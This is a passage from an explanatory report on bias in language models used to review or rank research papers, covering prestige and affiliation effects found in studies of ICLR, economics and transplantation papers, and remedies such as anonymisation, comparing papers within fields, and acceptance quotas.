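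At ICLR 2024, ten institutions supplied 37.2% of the papers that the model placed in the top tier and 26.7% of those that the reviewers placed there. At ICLR 2023, the figures were 43.8% and 27.0%. These percentages almost exactly match whole numbers of papers in the highest tier (32 and 23 of 86 in 2024, 39 and 24 of 89 in 2023). If the percentages do describe that tier, the 2024 difference is nine papers, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time. The 2023 difference, 15 papers, is harder to attribute to chance.

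The concentration could have several causes:

| Possible cause | How it could favour large institutions | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Names left in the text | The model reads an affiliation or an acknowledgement | Remove them and repeat the comparisons |
| Leakage | The model saw an earlier version with the authors' names during training | Use papers first written after the model's release |
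| Better-resourced work | Larger experiments make a stronger paper, or only a more impressive one | Match papers by the scale of their experiments |
| Choice of topic | Large institutions publish more in areas the model favours | Compare papers within each area |

The prompt had no field for authors, but it included each paper's main text. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the PDFs from OpenReview, where the final versions of accepted papers include authors' names and often acknowledgements, so the prompt could have contained some of this information.

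A model may recognise who wrote a paper even when the authors' names have been removed. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, removed the names from ten papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and asked GPT-4o mini who had written them. It answered correctly for six. The journal published the papers after the model's training data ended, but earlier versions and media coverage had already circulated. The larger concentration at ICLR 2023 fits this explanation, since those papers had been public for longer when the model's training data ended. With so few papers, though, the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

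Zhang and colleagues compared two selections from the same pool. The model's choices were more concentrated, but the comparison can't show which of these causes was responsible, or whether the model overrated large institutions or reviewers underrated them.

### Tests with matched authors and topics

SciJudge reads only titles, abstracts and dates, but these can still contain clues about who wrote a paper. Tong and colleagues tested whether SciJudge's gains from training depended on these clues.

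One test used 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer science professor as an author and came from the same three-month period and narrow subject category. Another used 245 pairs of papers from the same category and year, matched by topic using vectors like those in the nearest-neighbour test. The scoring rule was the same as in SciJudge's main test.

Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across the two tests and two model sizes, so SciJudge learned more than which professors, institutions or broad topics attract citations. The gains on the main test were larger, at 13.0 points for the 30-billion-parameter model and 19.2 for a smaller one. Some of the extra gain may have come from the cues that matching removes. But the author test also allowed smaller differences in citations, so its gains aren't directly comparable with those on the main test.

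Matching can't show that a judge is free from institutional bias. Suppose a judge's score for a paper is its estimate of quality, *q*, plus a bonus, *b*, for a famous university. If both papers come from that university, the difference between their scores is

(*q*ₐ + *b*) − (*q*ᵦ + *b*) = *q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ.

The bonus cancels, so the judge does equally well on these pairs whether *b* is zero or very large. Detecting the bonus requires comparing papers from different universities.

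The topic test has the same limit, since a judge that ranked all learning theory below all robotics could still do well on pairs from within either field. The papers in each of SciJudge's pairs came from the same category, so its high accuracy on mathematics papers isn't evidence that it would rank them fairly against applied work. Papers on similar topics can also differ in how fashionable they are, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't remove every bias in citations.

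### Changing only the name or the university

A more direct test for institutional bias keeps the paper the same and changes only its stated author or affiliation. Any consistent difference in the judge's ratings must then come from that change.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, did this with 252 papers from ICLR 2025 and nine models. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared the ratings. These are the results for papers that ICLR had accepted:

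| Model | Higher rating with strong university | Higher rating with weaker university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured strong universities, though most ratings didn't change with the affiliation. Some models mentioned the affiliation in their reviews, and one wrote: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. Most models often gave higher ratings to a senior researcher than to an undergraduate, and all nine favoured an author with 100 papers at leading venues over one with none.

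Whole-number ratings can hide a weak preference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that a model assigned to each. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the strong university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. A forced choice between two papers doesn't allow ties, so a slight preference could decide many close pairs. None of these studies tested this, because the models rated papers one at a time.

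The universities also differed in location. Each paper carried an author's name typical of the university's country, and the weaker group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, so part of the effect may be a reaction to nationality. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing universities in the same US state, such as Harvard with Bridgewater State. GPT-4o mini gave lower quality scores to papers from the less prestigious universities in the physical, biological and social sciences. Prestige had smaller and mostly uncertain effects on its recommendations to reject. The experiment produced 402,500 responses but used only ten papers, so the results might not hold for a wider range of research.

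Famous names raise ratings in economics too. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 27 versions of each of 330 papers: one without names, 20 with different authors and six with different institutions. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher with a leading male economist's name than with no name. That was more than the difference in ratings between papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those from journals ranked 51 to 75. Invented names made no clear difference, which suggests that the models rewarded fame rather than penalising unknown authors.

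All four models favoured MIT and Harvard, and all except Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured famous economists. Human reviewers can react far more strongly to an author's fame. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which reviewers judged a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. The reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw the colleague's.

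*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, *JMIR AI*, 2026) reports a contrary result from medical research. Five open models predicted which quarter of a journal ranking each of 200 papers came from. Each model was given every paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. Affiliation had no statistically significant effect on any model's predictions, though the effect was close to significant for two.

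That result is weak evidence that the models are fair. They guessed the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, where chance is 25%, and put most papers in the middle two quarters. A bias would be hard to detect in a model that barely distinguishes between papers. The test also used only two institutions, and the less prestigious one, the Walter Reed Army Institute, is still fairly well known. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of abstracts in which affiliation changed GPT-3.5's acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in an earlier study of human reviewers.

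### Removing names, comparing within fields and setting quotas

Removing names and affiliations takes little work, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it. A program should also remove acknowledgements and links to authors' code. This stops names on the page from influencing the model, but the model may still recognise a paper from its training data. Howell and colleagues reworded titles and abstracts until GPT-4o mini could no longer identify the authors. Doing that for a whole conference would take more work and might change the papers' claims. It would also not remove any advantage that comes from expensive experiments.

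Comparing papers only within a field prevents a judge from ranking one field below another. In the example at the start of this section, judge Y orders the theory and applied papers perfectly within each field. If the conference took the best paper from each field, judge Y would choose T1 and A1, the same papers that would be chosen using the label.

The fields must be neither too narrow nor too broad. NAIPv2 reached its AUC of 0.782 with training pairs from the same topic cluster and year. The AUC fell to 0.556 when Zhao and colleagues grouped papers by keywords instead, because there were so many keywords that few papers shared one. Very large groups are also a problem because they mix subjects that reviewers judge by different standards. Comparing papers within a field also does not remove biases inside that field, such as a preference for familiar methods.

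A conference that ranks each field separately also needs quotas to set how many papers it accepts from each. In Zhang and colleagues' test, when the model had to choose the same share of papers from each area as the reviewers did, its choices averaged 18.97 citations instead of 20.00, a drop of only about 5%. Part of that drop may reflect differences in citations between areas.

A conference that replaced reviewers with a model wouldn't have the reviewers' acceptance rates for each area to copy. It could use the previous year's rates. In the three areas with figures for both years, these were within 7 percentage points of the 2024 rates. But this would preserve any unfairness in past decisions and respond slowly when a field improved. Accepting the same percentage in every area would avoid relying on past decisions, but it would penalise fields with unusually strong submissions. Authors could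 also describe a paper as belonging to whichever area had the more generous quota.

Quotas might also reduce the other two effects if they come partly from the model's choice of areas. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity and institutional concentration only for the ranking without quotas. Measuring them with quotas would need no new comparisons.
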